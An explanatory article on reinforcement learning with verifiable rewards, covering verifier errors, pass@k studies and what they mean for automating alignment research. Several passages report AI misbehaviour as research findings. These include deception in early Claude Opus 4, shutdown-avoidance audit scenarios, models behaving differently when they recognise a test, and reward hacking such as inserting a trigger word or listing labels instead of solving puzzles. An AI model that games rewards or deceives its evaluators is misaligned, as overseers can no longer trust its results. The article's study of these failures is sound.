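# Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards and the uneven growth of AI research skills

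## Empirical and conceptual research, and what makes an answer checkable

Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains an AI language model by using a computer program to check its answers and rewarding the correct ones. Since late 2024 it has been the main way to improve these models' reasoning. It suits mathematics and programming, where a program can compare a result with an answer key or run code against tests. Much of research involves questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether a hypothesis is worth a year's work or whether an argument about the future is sound. AI models have improved faster at some research skills than at others, and researchers disagree about how much of this gap comes from RLVR and whether the gap will last.

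### How developers train a language model

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers build one in stages, starting with pretraining, which exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI capabilities and risks. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but does little except continue the text it receives.

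The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

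Developers call that further training post-training. It includes imitation, in which the model trains on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and each one receives a reward or a penalty. An algorithm then adjusts the model so that attempts like the rewarded ones become more likely. What the model learns from reinforcement learning therefore depends on where the reward comes from.

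For chatbots, the reward first came from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. Asking them about every response would cost too much, so developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict their choices and supply the rewards (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard recipe in 2022, and ChatGPT made the method famous. However, a reward model scores responses without access to the correct answer, and its score is only a stand-in for quality. A chatbot trained heavily to raise that score can drift towards responses that score well without being better, such as long ones.

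RLVR replaces the reward model with a verifier. The verifier may be an answer key, a set of software tests or a proof checker (a program that confirms every step of a mathematical proof). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes this as a change from "subjective preference to verifiable outcomes".

Developers have used this training mainly to make reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares two systems on a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line. The reasoning system checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each clue and settled on the coffee bean. The extra steps use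 more computing power, both in training and each time someone uses the model.

### Empirical, formal and conceptual research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate its results. He writes about alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, but the sorting applies to any field. At one end is research he calls "number go up", which has a single clear metric. For example, researchers change a model and measure whether it predicts internet text more accurately. Research he calls "normal science" involves looser questions, such as whether an experiment was well conducted or whether an interpretation fits the rest of the data. Experiments still catch many wrong answers there, and experts in fields like physics and biology have come to agree on a good deal over the years. Both kinds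 are empirical research, meaning that experiment or measurement can test the results.

Conceptual research is research that neither experiment nor formal proof can readily check, so it relies on argument. Carlsmith's typical examples are philosophy, futurism and certain kinds of political debate. Disagreement in these fields is wide and persistent, and he thinks people have a fairly weak record of judging such work, though he also thinks there has been progress.

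This definition does not depend on the kind of thinking involved. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research, because predictions and mathematics could test it. A biologist is also thinking conceptually when she suspects that a standard measurement does not capture what everyone assumes it does, but further experiments may well show whether she is right. Timing matters too. A forecast about 2040 has a true answer, but anyone judging the forecast now cannot check it against that answer.

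The definition also does not imply that conceptual research is harder for a machine to do. Carlsmith already found the leading models of early 2025 better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. He also points out that feedback on an argument does not have to wait for laboratory experiments, which could make conceptual research easier to automate in one respect.

Formal research establishes its results by proof. Carlsmith classes mathematics as normal science, since the methods for evaluating it are strong and well established and human readers have long been decent judges of whether a proof is correct. For training, however, formal research deserves its own category, because a proof checker can serve directly as a verifier without an experiment or a human reader.

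Alignment research contains all of these. Whether a training method reduces deception is an empirical question, which researchers can approach by running the same tests on a model before and after the training. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, recalls that early versions of Claude Opus 4 had record rates of deception, and that Anthropic removed most of the deception before release. To measure misbehaviour in general, Leike prefers automated auditing. One AI agent receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the model being tested can avoid only by harming people, and tries to draw that model into acting badly. A separate model then judges the transcript. Leike calls this measure very imperfect but the best available.

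A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, and researchers have tried to define mathematically when a defence against backdoors is possible. Proving a theorem from such a definition would be formal research, and a reader or a proof checker could verify the proof. No proof can show whether the definition captures the danger that people worry about, which is presumably why Carlsmith lists the attempt to formalise the idea as conceptual work.

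The clearest example of conceptual research is an argument about what a safety test shows. A low rate of deception in testing is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside the test, and a model that recognises the test might not. Experiments can help. When Anthropic removed training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise evaluations, the model became both less aware of being tested and less misaligned. Leike's best guess is that such awareness plays a fairly minor role. But it still takes argument to get from these results to a judgment about whether a much more capable system is safe. As Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, nobody can put an advanced AI in a position to cause serious harm and watch what happens.

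Questions can also move between categories. Deceptive AI was purely theoretical until models became capable enough for researchers to test some of the hypotheses about it. For Carlsmith, the category depends on whether a test is available by the time someone needs to evaluate the work.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

A related distinction, between crisp and fuzzy, applies to single tasks. It comes from a 2024 essay by Leike, and Bowkis and colleagues treat it as a spectrum. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. Examples from Bowkis and colleagues include proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the outcome, as they might about what a research paper implies.

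Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. It is difficult to say exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet almost anyone can tell whether there is a bus in it. Similarly, people can recognise good prose well enough to give a useful training signal without being able to write down the rules. The troublesome tasks are the ones that Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise, where people make systematic errors of judgement. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, although they had no supporting evidence for it. They changed their minds only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

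The example also shows that empirical research includes fuzzy tasks. Choosing the next experiment is a fuzzy task in any laboratory, even if the experiment has a clear result. Crisp tasks contain fuzzy parts too. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to present what it finds. A reader who commented on *Alignment is not solved* made the same point about software, saying that someone writing a new codebase makes dozens of such decisions, such as how to keep the code legible and which patterns in a plot deserve attention. Tests can confirm that the code runs correctly, but they don't check most of those decisions.

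### Three claims about the training

The argument over RLVR and research involves three claims that are easy to run together:

- AI's gains since 2024 have concentrated on tasks whose answers a program can check.
- RLVR caused that concentration.
- The gains do not carry over to open-ended tasks, which have no reference answer and whose results people must judge.

The claim that RLVR caused the concentration can be true only if the concentration exists. Apart from that, the truth of one claim does not settle the others. If developers improved mathematics through RLVR and essay-writing just as quickly through human feedback, progress would look even whether or not anything carried over from one to the other. If RLVR instead produced the largest gains in mathematics and smaller gains in open-ended work, the training would have made progress uneven, but the claim that nothing carries over would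 be false.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports the claim about concentration, reporting that reasoning systems have improved especially at mathematics, coding and scientific research. But checkable tasks are also the easiest to build tests from. *Benchmarking real work*, which proposes collecting test tasks from the everyday work of software engineers, argues that existing test sets contain too few fuzzy tasks. Scores on these sets may therefore overstate what models can do in long projects. They are also a poor guide to whether fuzzy skills have stood still or improved unmeasured.

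It is harder to show that RLVR caused the faster progress in checkable fields than to show that progress was concentrated there. In *TASTE* (2026), a study of how well models judge research proposals, Baig, Joren and Benton observe that efforts to automate research mostly focus on domains with crisp metrics, such as mathematics and software engineering. Carlsmith remarks that AI systems are generally much better at tasks where people have tried hard to make them good. Together, these observations suggest a rival explanation, that companies may have put more data and engineering into mathematics and code, which would have raised scores there under almost any training method. Good evaluation also helps developers who never use it as a reward, because they can see which changes to a system work and keep those. Since these explanations also fit the evidence that checkable fields advanced fastest,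 isolating the effect of RLVR takes experiments that vary the training and hold everything else fixed.

The sharpest disagreement is over transfer, meaning improvement on kinds of tasks that the training did not include. Bowkis and colleagues discuss a suggestion, which they trace to a February 2026 interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of largely checkable tasks will produce general ability, including at fuzzy tasks. Models already write well, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that direct training explains this better than transfer does, because writing is easy to supervise and developers train for it with human feedback or with an AI's critiques of its own work. They offer no experiment, but their argument does weaken writing as evidence of transfer, since a model's skill at an open-ended task reveals little about transfer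 if developers also trained it on tasks of that kind.

### Why the answer matters for AI safety

Some plans for making advanced AI safe rely on AI to do much of the alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues call this a leading proposal, and Carlsmith favours a version of it. Developers would first build agents that can write code, run experiments and design tests, and become confident that these agents are not pursuing hidden goals. The agents would then help gather evidence that the next, more capable generation is safe, and AI would take over more of the research with each generation.

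Part of that research is conceptual. Someone has to decide how far a result from one experiment applies elsewhere, and how strongly a set of results supports a conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a new model is safe. If all ten rest on the same unproven theory of how models behave, they provide much weaker evidence than ten independent findings, and a reader who misses this will be far too confident. In most sciences, later work would expose the mistake. In AI safety, a developer might release a dangerous system before anyone noticed the mistake. If training on checkable tasks makes AI better at running experiments but this kind of judgement lags, the plan would produce evidence faster than anyone could soundly interpret it.

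Leike is more hopeful, though he concedes that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025 despite working on them for much of the year. Researchers have already found ways to measure progress in several areas of alignment, and he says decisions that call for taste take up only a small fraction of his team's research time. Automating the engineering alone would let the same people do far more. Carlsmith expects the full path to a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, to need a good deal of conceptual work. But he is cautiously optimistic that building an AI able to do alignment research will not require major untestable conceptual advances. He says the people he has met range from those who think conceptual alignment research is basically the only kind that matters to those who think it is basically irrelevant.

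## How reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards works

### One training step

RLVR starts with a task whose result a program can check. Suppose the task is to multiply 17 by 24, with 408 in the answer key. The model writes several complete attempts, called rollouts. It picks each word partly at random, so the rollouts differ. One might multiply 17 by 20 and by 4 and add the results, while another might drop a digit halfway through.

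The verifier extracts the final answer from each rollout, compares it with the key, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Nothing the model wrote before the answer affects this result. The training algorithm then gives each rollout an advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of the group, and adjusts the model to make rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The slightly changed model then attempts the next tasks.

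*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this process at full scale. Each training step for an early version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question. Training ran for 10,400 steps, or more than five million rollouts. DeepSeek initially limited each rollout to 32,768 tokens (words or word fragments) and later doubled the limit. It also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format, but did not show it any examples of how to reason.

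### The objective and the advantage

*Tulu 3* (2024), the paper that gave RLVR its name, defines the aim of the training as making the average of this quantity as large as possible:

v(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the task, y is the model's response, and v is the verifier's reward, which was 10 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how far the probabilities of the model in training, π, have moved from those of a saved reference model, π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty for this change. RLHF has the same objective, except that a reward model's score replaces v.

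The penalty is there because a model can improve on the rewarded tasks while getting worse at others. When the Tülu researchers lowered β, the model moved further from its starting point, and its average score across a broad set of tests usually fell. DeepSeek allowed much more movement by setting β to 0.001 and replacing the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps.

To pursue this objective, an algorithm needs a standard against which to compare each rollout. Tülu 3 used an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains an additional model to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the additional model and compares the rollouts for a task with one another. This saves memory, but developers usually have to generate many more rollouts per task, as the textbook *Reinforcement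 Learning from Human Feedback* explains. GRPO calculates the advantage of a rollout as

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the rollout's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in its group.

Suppose that 2 of 8 rollouts reach 408. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The two correct rollouts lie 0.75 above the mean and the six wrong ones lie 0.25 below it, which gives a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct rollout therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. The same calculation for other groups of eight gives these values:

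| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a large positive advantage, and a rare failure gets a large negative one. If all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, note that such groups are common and that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards them. RLVR therefore needs tasks that the model already solves some of the time. A research problem that it never solves provides no signal, even with a perfect verifier.

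Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give a simplified formula for the update. The change to the model is proportional to the average, over the group, of

A · ∇ log π(y | x)

The second factor is a gradient, which gives the direction to change the model's internal numbers to make this rollout more likely. An advantage of +1.73 moves the model in that direction, and −0.58 moves it a shorter distance the opposite way. The full version of GRPO also limits how much the algorithm can gain by changing a rollout's probability in a single update, which keeps training stable.

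Each rollout gets a single advantage value, which applies to everything in it. If a successful rollout contains a wrong turn that the model later corrected, the update makes the wrong turn more likely along with the correction. Useful steps become more likely over many rollouts only because they appear more often in successful ones.

### Right answers from flawed reasoning

Since the reward depends only on the final answer, a rollout with two errors that cancel out gets the same reward as one with sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues argue that training still favours sound reasoning on average, as long as it leads to correct answers more often than flawed reasoning.

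For example, suppose that half of the rollouts for a task reason soundly and that 90% of these reach the right answer, compared with 30% of the flawed ones. The mean reward is then 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. A flawed rollout that happens to be right gets an advantage of +0.82, the same as a sound one that is right. But most flawed rollouts fail, so their average advantage is −0.61, compared with +0.61 for sound rollouts, and sound reasoning becomes more common over time.

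The argument fails for tasks where a shortcut works as well as reasoning, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training could then reinforce the shortcut. They trained a model with 32 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics questions and had another language model check its reasoning. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose steadily. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of those responses still contained flawed reasoning. The checking model can also make mistakes, although the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand. The result suggests that a high score on checkable questions overstates how well a model reasons, which matters for any research task where people rely on the argument as well as the answer.

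### Three kinds of verifier

**Answer matching** compares the model's final answer with a key. It usually errs by rejecting correct answers written in a different form from the key. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "sodium chloride" and "NaCl", which name the same substance but do not match as text. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the mathematics answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but on average the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

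Which answers are accepted depends heavily on small choices in the checking software. When researchers rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. One checker also accepted wrong answers, passing whole numbers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or larger.

Developers can replace the matching rules with a language model that compares the answer with the key. The model handles unusual wording better but introduces other errors. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Li and colleagues found that models trained for checking were more accurate than general ones, with a top accuracy of 96.48% in chemistry.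 However, the trained models tended to miss valid answers in unfamiliar forms.

**Software tests** run the model's code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They tend to accept wrong code, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests left out. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) points out that the problem gets worse for harder programming tasks, which have fewer tests and increasingly rely on model-written ones.

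The studies that Gupta and Joshi review show how large the gaps in tests can be. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems. When researchers gave it 80 times as many tests, the measured success of AI models fell by up to 28.9%. In SWE-bench Verified, the tasks are repairs to real software, and an automated search found a wrong repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of the tasks sampled. Stricter tests are not easy to produce automatically. When language models wrote tests to close the gaps, 61.9% were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

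**Proof checkers** are the strictest verifiers. They check proofs of statements written in a formal language such as Lean. A proof that passes establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not express the problem its author intended. For instance, if its assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, and a valid proof is worthless. An audit of five collections of formal problems reported 4,833 faults, some of which made problems trivially easy and others impossible to prove.

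### Which errors damage training

A verifier that makes mistakes can still be useful. Suppose it wrongly rewards 10% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 20% of correct ones. Correct answers then receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1, a gap of 0.7. In general, the gap is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. *Rate or Fate?* argues that random errors mainly slow learning as long as this gap is positive. If the gap is zero, the reward doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and if it is negative, training favours wrong answers.

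Several experiments are consistent with this, within limits. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were correct. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a similar pattern with software tests, where raising both error rates from 5% to 30% lowered the best average reward only from 0.892 to 0.869. But another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when researchers reversed just 30% of the rewards, so the size of the gap cannot be the only factor.

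Verifier errors that a model can learn to trigger do far more harm. In a controlled experiment on arithmetic, researchers altered the verifier to also reward wrong responses containing the word "python". The model's accuracy on a single attempt fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. The model learned to include the word, which was easier than solving the problem. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task.

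DeepSeek said it used rules instead of a reward model on reasoning tasks to avoid reward hacking. Rule-based rewards make hacking harder but do not prevent it. On a set of logic puzzles, models were supposed to find a general rule that explained some examples, but the verifier checked only whether each example had the right label. The trained models learned to list each example's label instead of finding the rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. In research, too, a verifier often checks something easier to measure than what people want, and a more capable model is more likely to find the difference.

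### From o1 to mixed rewards

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced the reasoning model o1. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved 12%. OpenAI credited large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought, but did not say which tasks it used or how it checked the answers. We can therefore only infer that o1 learned through RLVR, though the inference is a natural one given what other developers published soon afterwards.

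Tülu 3 followed in November 2024 with an open description of the method. The researchers used about 30,000 tasks, half mathematics problems and half instructions that a program could check. They acknowledged that others had already trained models on answer matching, and presented their contribution as applying it to several kinds of task within a general training process. The gains were modest. For the version with 8 billion parameters, RLVR raised the score on a set of school mathematics problems from 84.3% to 87.6%, the score on harder competition problems from 42.0% to 43.7%, and the average over all tests, including knowledge, coding and safety, by only 0.4 points.

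In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 showed that the method could do much more. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a base model and learned from rule-based rewards alone. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew longer as training continued. Researchers disagree about whether such gains are new abilities or more reliable use of old ones. R1-Zero also had weaknesses. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, its responses were hard to read, and it did poorly at writing and general questions.

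To fix this, DeepSeek added training on example responses and a later round of reinforcement learning. In that round, rules still scored mathematics, code and logic, while reward models scored helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used the reward models only in the last 400 of the round's 1,700 steps, because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. The model that made RLVR famous therefore got some of its open-ended skills from other training.

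By 2026, the mixture had become more complex. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers have extended RLVR to tasks that a language model scores against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, DeepSeek first trained specialist models for different domains with GRPO. Rules and software tests can supply the rewards for tasks that are easy to verify. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek replaced the older kind of reward model with the model in training, which judges responses using rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves the model's judging along with its answers. DeepSeek then used distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others. Earlier versions had used a round of mixed reinforcement learning at this point.

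Mixing rewards may also work better than relying on one kind. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study in which combining verifiable rewards for questions with definite answers with rubric rewards for open-ended ones outperformed using either alone. If a commercial model was trained with both, we can learn little about RLVR alone from its abilities.

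### The cost of further training

The announcement of o1 included two charts. One showed accuracy on the AIME rising as OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning, and the other showed it rising as the model used more compute on each answer. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the scale from the spacing of the marks. He estimated that about 100 times more training compute raised o1's accuracy from roughly 33% to 66%, while about 100 times more compute per answer raised it from roughly 20% to 80%. At these rates, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take about 10,000 times more training compute. A later chart for o3, o1's successor, fits this estimate, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

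One reason RLVR takes so much computing is that the model learns little from each rollout. In pretraining, the model predicts every word of a text and is corrected on each one, whereas in RLVR it may write tens of thousands of words and get back a single 0 or 1. Ord estimates that RLVR provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computing as pretraining.

The early increases were nevertheless cheap, because developers started from so little. Ord suggests that reinforcement learning may have added only about 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models. By July 2025, Grok 4 had used about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, according to a chart from its developer, xAI. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would then make the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. Ord concluded in October 2025 that the period of cheap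 gains was nearly over. The training curves he used cover only the AIME, but charts comparing o3 with OpenAI's later GPT-5 on software and science tests fit the same pattern if GPT-5 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning. The curves also describe only more of the same training, and better algorithms or a better choice of tasks could produce more improvement for the same computing power.

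## Whether the training adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose fivefold during training. The model may have learned to solve problems that were previously beyond it, or it may have already been able to solve them occasionally and training made its successful approaches more frequent. Reliability is valuable either way, but a model that only becomes more reliable will not start producing ideas that were out of its reach before.

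### Pass@k

Researchers tell these explanations apart by giving a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures how reliable the model is, while pass@256 roughly measures its coverage, the share of problems it can solve at all.

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each of them 2% of the time, so its pass@1 is 2%. The chance of failing 256 times in a row is 0.98^256, or about 0.6%, so its pass@256 is about 99%. After training, the model solves one problem 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its pass@1 has risen to 45%, but its pass@256 has fallen to 50%. The trained model scores higher with up to 34 attempts per problem, and the base model scores higher with 35 or more.

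A high pass@256 is more useful when someone can identify the successful attempt. A proof checker can find a valid proof among 256 attempts, but a person has to read 256 philosophy essays to find the one good one.

### The 2025 finding

The debate took off in April 2025, when Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after RLVR. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six sets of mathematics problems, and related models on programming and on problems with images. The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts (k) rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every set of mathematics problems. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base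 model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

Yue and colleagues also trained a model themselves and measured it along the way. These are its scores on 821 competition problems that they had kept out of the training:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in reliability came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in coverage came afterwards.

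They concluded that the correct reasoning was already present in the base model and that RLVR only made it more likely to appear. One base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, a trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved 19 of the same 20. The base model also assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability as its own more typical ones, although this comparison covered only two problems.

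Coverage did increase when a model learned by imitation. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every k. The limit seemed to come from reinforcement learning, which can only reward solutions the model itself produces.

This result came from open models and fairly short training. The 450 steps in the table amount to about 460,000 rollouts, less than a tenth of what DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the outcome.

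### Evidence that coverage can grow

One objection is that large values of k reward lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one. Wen and colleagues describe a base model that assumed a rhombus was a square and still got the correct answer, 480.

They therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct, and used another language model to check each solution three times. Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its RLVR-trained version when only answers counted, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning counted too, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. It had little or no advantage on two easier sets, where the base model could reach sound solutions with enough attempts. It had none on Minerva, whose physics questions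 differed from the problems used in training.

Lucky guesses can't explain all of the base model's correct answers, though. When Yue and colleagues read solutions to the hardest AIME problems that their base model had solved, they found sound reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. The checking model may also have overrated the trained model's reasoning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training might have taught the model to write reasoning in which the checker finds no errors.

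Programming gives clearer evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B solved more problems than its starting model on most versions of LiveCodeBench, even when both models had many attempts. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so RLVR added something beyond imitation. But they found no clear gain in coverage for a different model trained from the same starting point with RLVR on mathematics.

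Longer training may also help. *ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues, reported new kinds of reasoning after prolonged reinforcement learning, along with some loss of coverage, according to Wen and colleagues. Liu and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had been limited to one field, such as mathematics, and had stopped before the models explored much.

The largest reported gain comes from changing which problems the model is trained on. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find those at the edge of its ability. They then trained it on 20 to 43 worked solutions from a stronger model, and finally with RLVR on problems of suitable difficulty.

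The curriculum raised average pass@256 on three mathematics tests by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. In 538 cases across the five models, the base model failed a test problem in all 256 attempts. The curriculum turned 226 of these into successes, but the number of unsolved cases fell only to 350 because in 38 other cases the models no longer solved a problem they had solved before.

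This does not show that reinforcement learning alone can add abilities, because the worked solutions brought in reasoning from outside and the study has no comparison that separates their effect from that of the reinforcement learning. Some of the starting scores are also puzzling. One of the five models solved at most 3.3% of AIME problems on its first attempt, although Wen and colleagues had relied on the same model to check AIME solutions. The test conditions may have understated its ability. If so, part of the measured gain could come from learning to give answers in the expected form and length.

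### Why the results differ

Training can make some problems solvable for a model and others unsolvable, and pass@256 shows only the net change. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed individual problems during the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number stopped being solvable.

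Much of that loss came with almost no gain in pass@1. Between the 5th and the 20th pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Chen and colleagues explain that if a model solves a problem in one of eight rollouts, its success rate is probably around 1/8, so its chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts is already almost exactly 1. More practice on that problem can't improve coverage, but it keeps concentrating the model on the solutions it already produces most often. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Their training method penalises wrong answers directly, so unlike GRPO, it can learn from a group of rollouts that all fail.

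According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the problems that the base model rarely solves are most at risk. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, for example, 85% of groups of eight rollouts contain no success and give GRPO no training signal. Meanwhile, updates from other problems can make the correct solution even rarer.

In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that the balance between adding abilities and making existing ones more reliable depends on how well the model already knows the field. They trained an image classifier mostly on a few common handwritten digits, then used reinforcement learning on the rare ones. Coverage rose at first, then fell as the classifier forgot the common digits. In their view, language models behave similarly. Training on hard problems extends what a model can do, but in a field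 it already knows well, such as mathematics, forgetting can cancel out the gain. In an unfamiliar field the model has less to forget, so the gain is visible.

Coverage does not always fall, even in mathematics. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, measured a model with 1 billion parameters at 13 points during training. On school mathematics problems, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still interpret the gains as greater reliability, because the model could solve nearly all the problems before training. Their measurements of its internal activity also showed no improvement in telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. However, the gain of only 3.3 points in pass@1 suggests that the training was fairly light, so longer runs could still produce larger internal changes.

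Overall, ordinary RLVR seems mainly to make existing abilities more reliable, but the stronger claim that it can never add any looks wrong.

### From small models to the largest

All these results come from open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues note that most studies use models in this range because RLVR is expensive. Leading commercial models are far larger, and their developers rarely publish versions from before and after each stage of training, so outside researchers can't repeat the comparison on them.

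Reinforcement learning should need an occasional correct solution to reward whatever the model's size, but the losses seen in small models may be larger or smaller in commercial ones. A larger base model can solve more problems before this training, and commercial training covers more fields and lasts much longer, which could either increase or reduce coverage. Commercial models may also learn by imitating other models, which increased coverage in the 2025 study. AI systems have now proved conjectures that had been open for decades, so the results from small models do not establish a limit on what AI can discover.

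### Could an earlier version be better at philosophy?

*The best model for philosophy and conceptual research*, an essay from August 2026, suggests that RLVR may narrow the range of ideas a model produces and discourage it from saying "I don't know". If so, a copy of the model saved earlier in training (a checkpoint) might do better philosophy than the finished model. As far as the essay's author knows, nobody has tested this.

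The pass@k studies offer only indirect support because they all used problems with checkable answers. Losing a rare solution to a mathematics problem resembles losing an unusual philosophical argument, but a model could instead keep all its arguments and just phrase them more uniformly.

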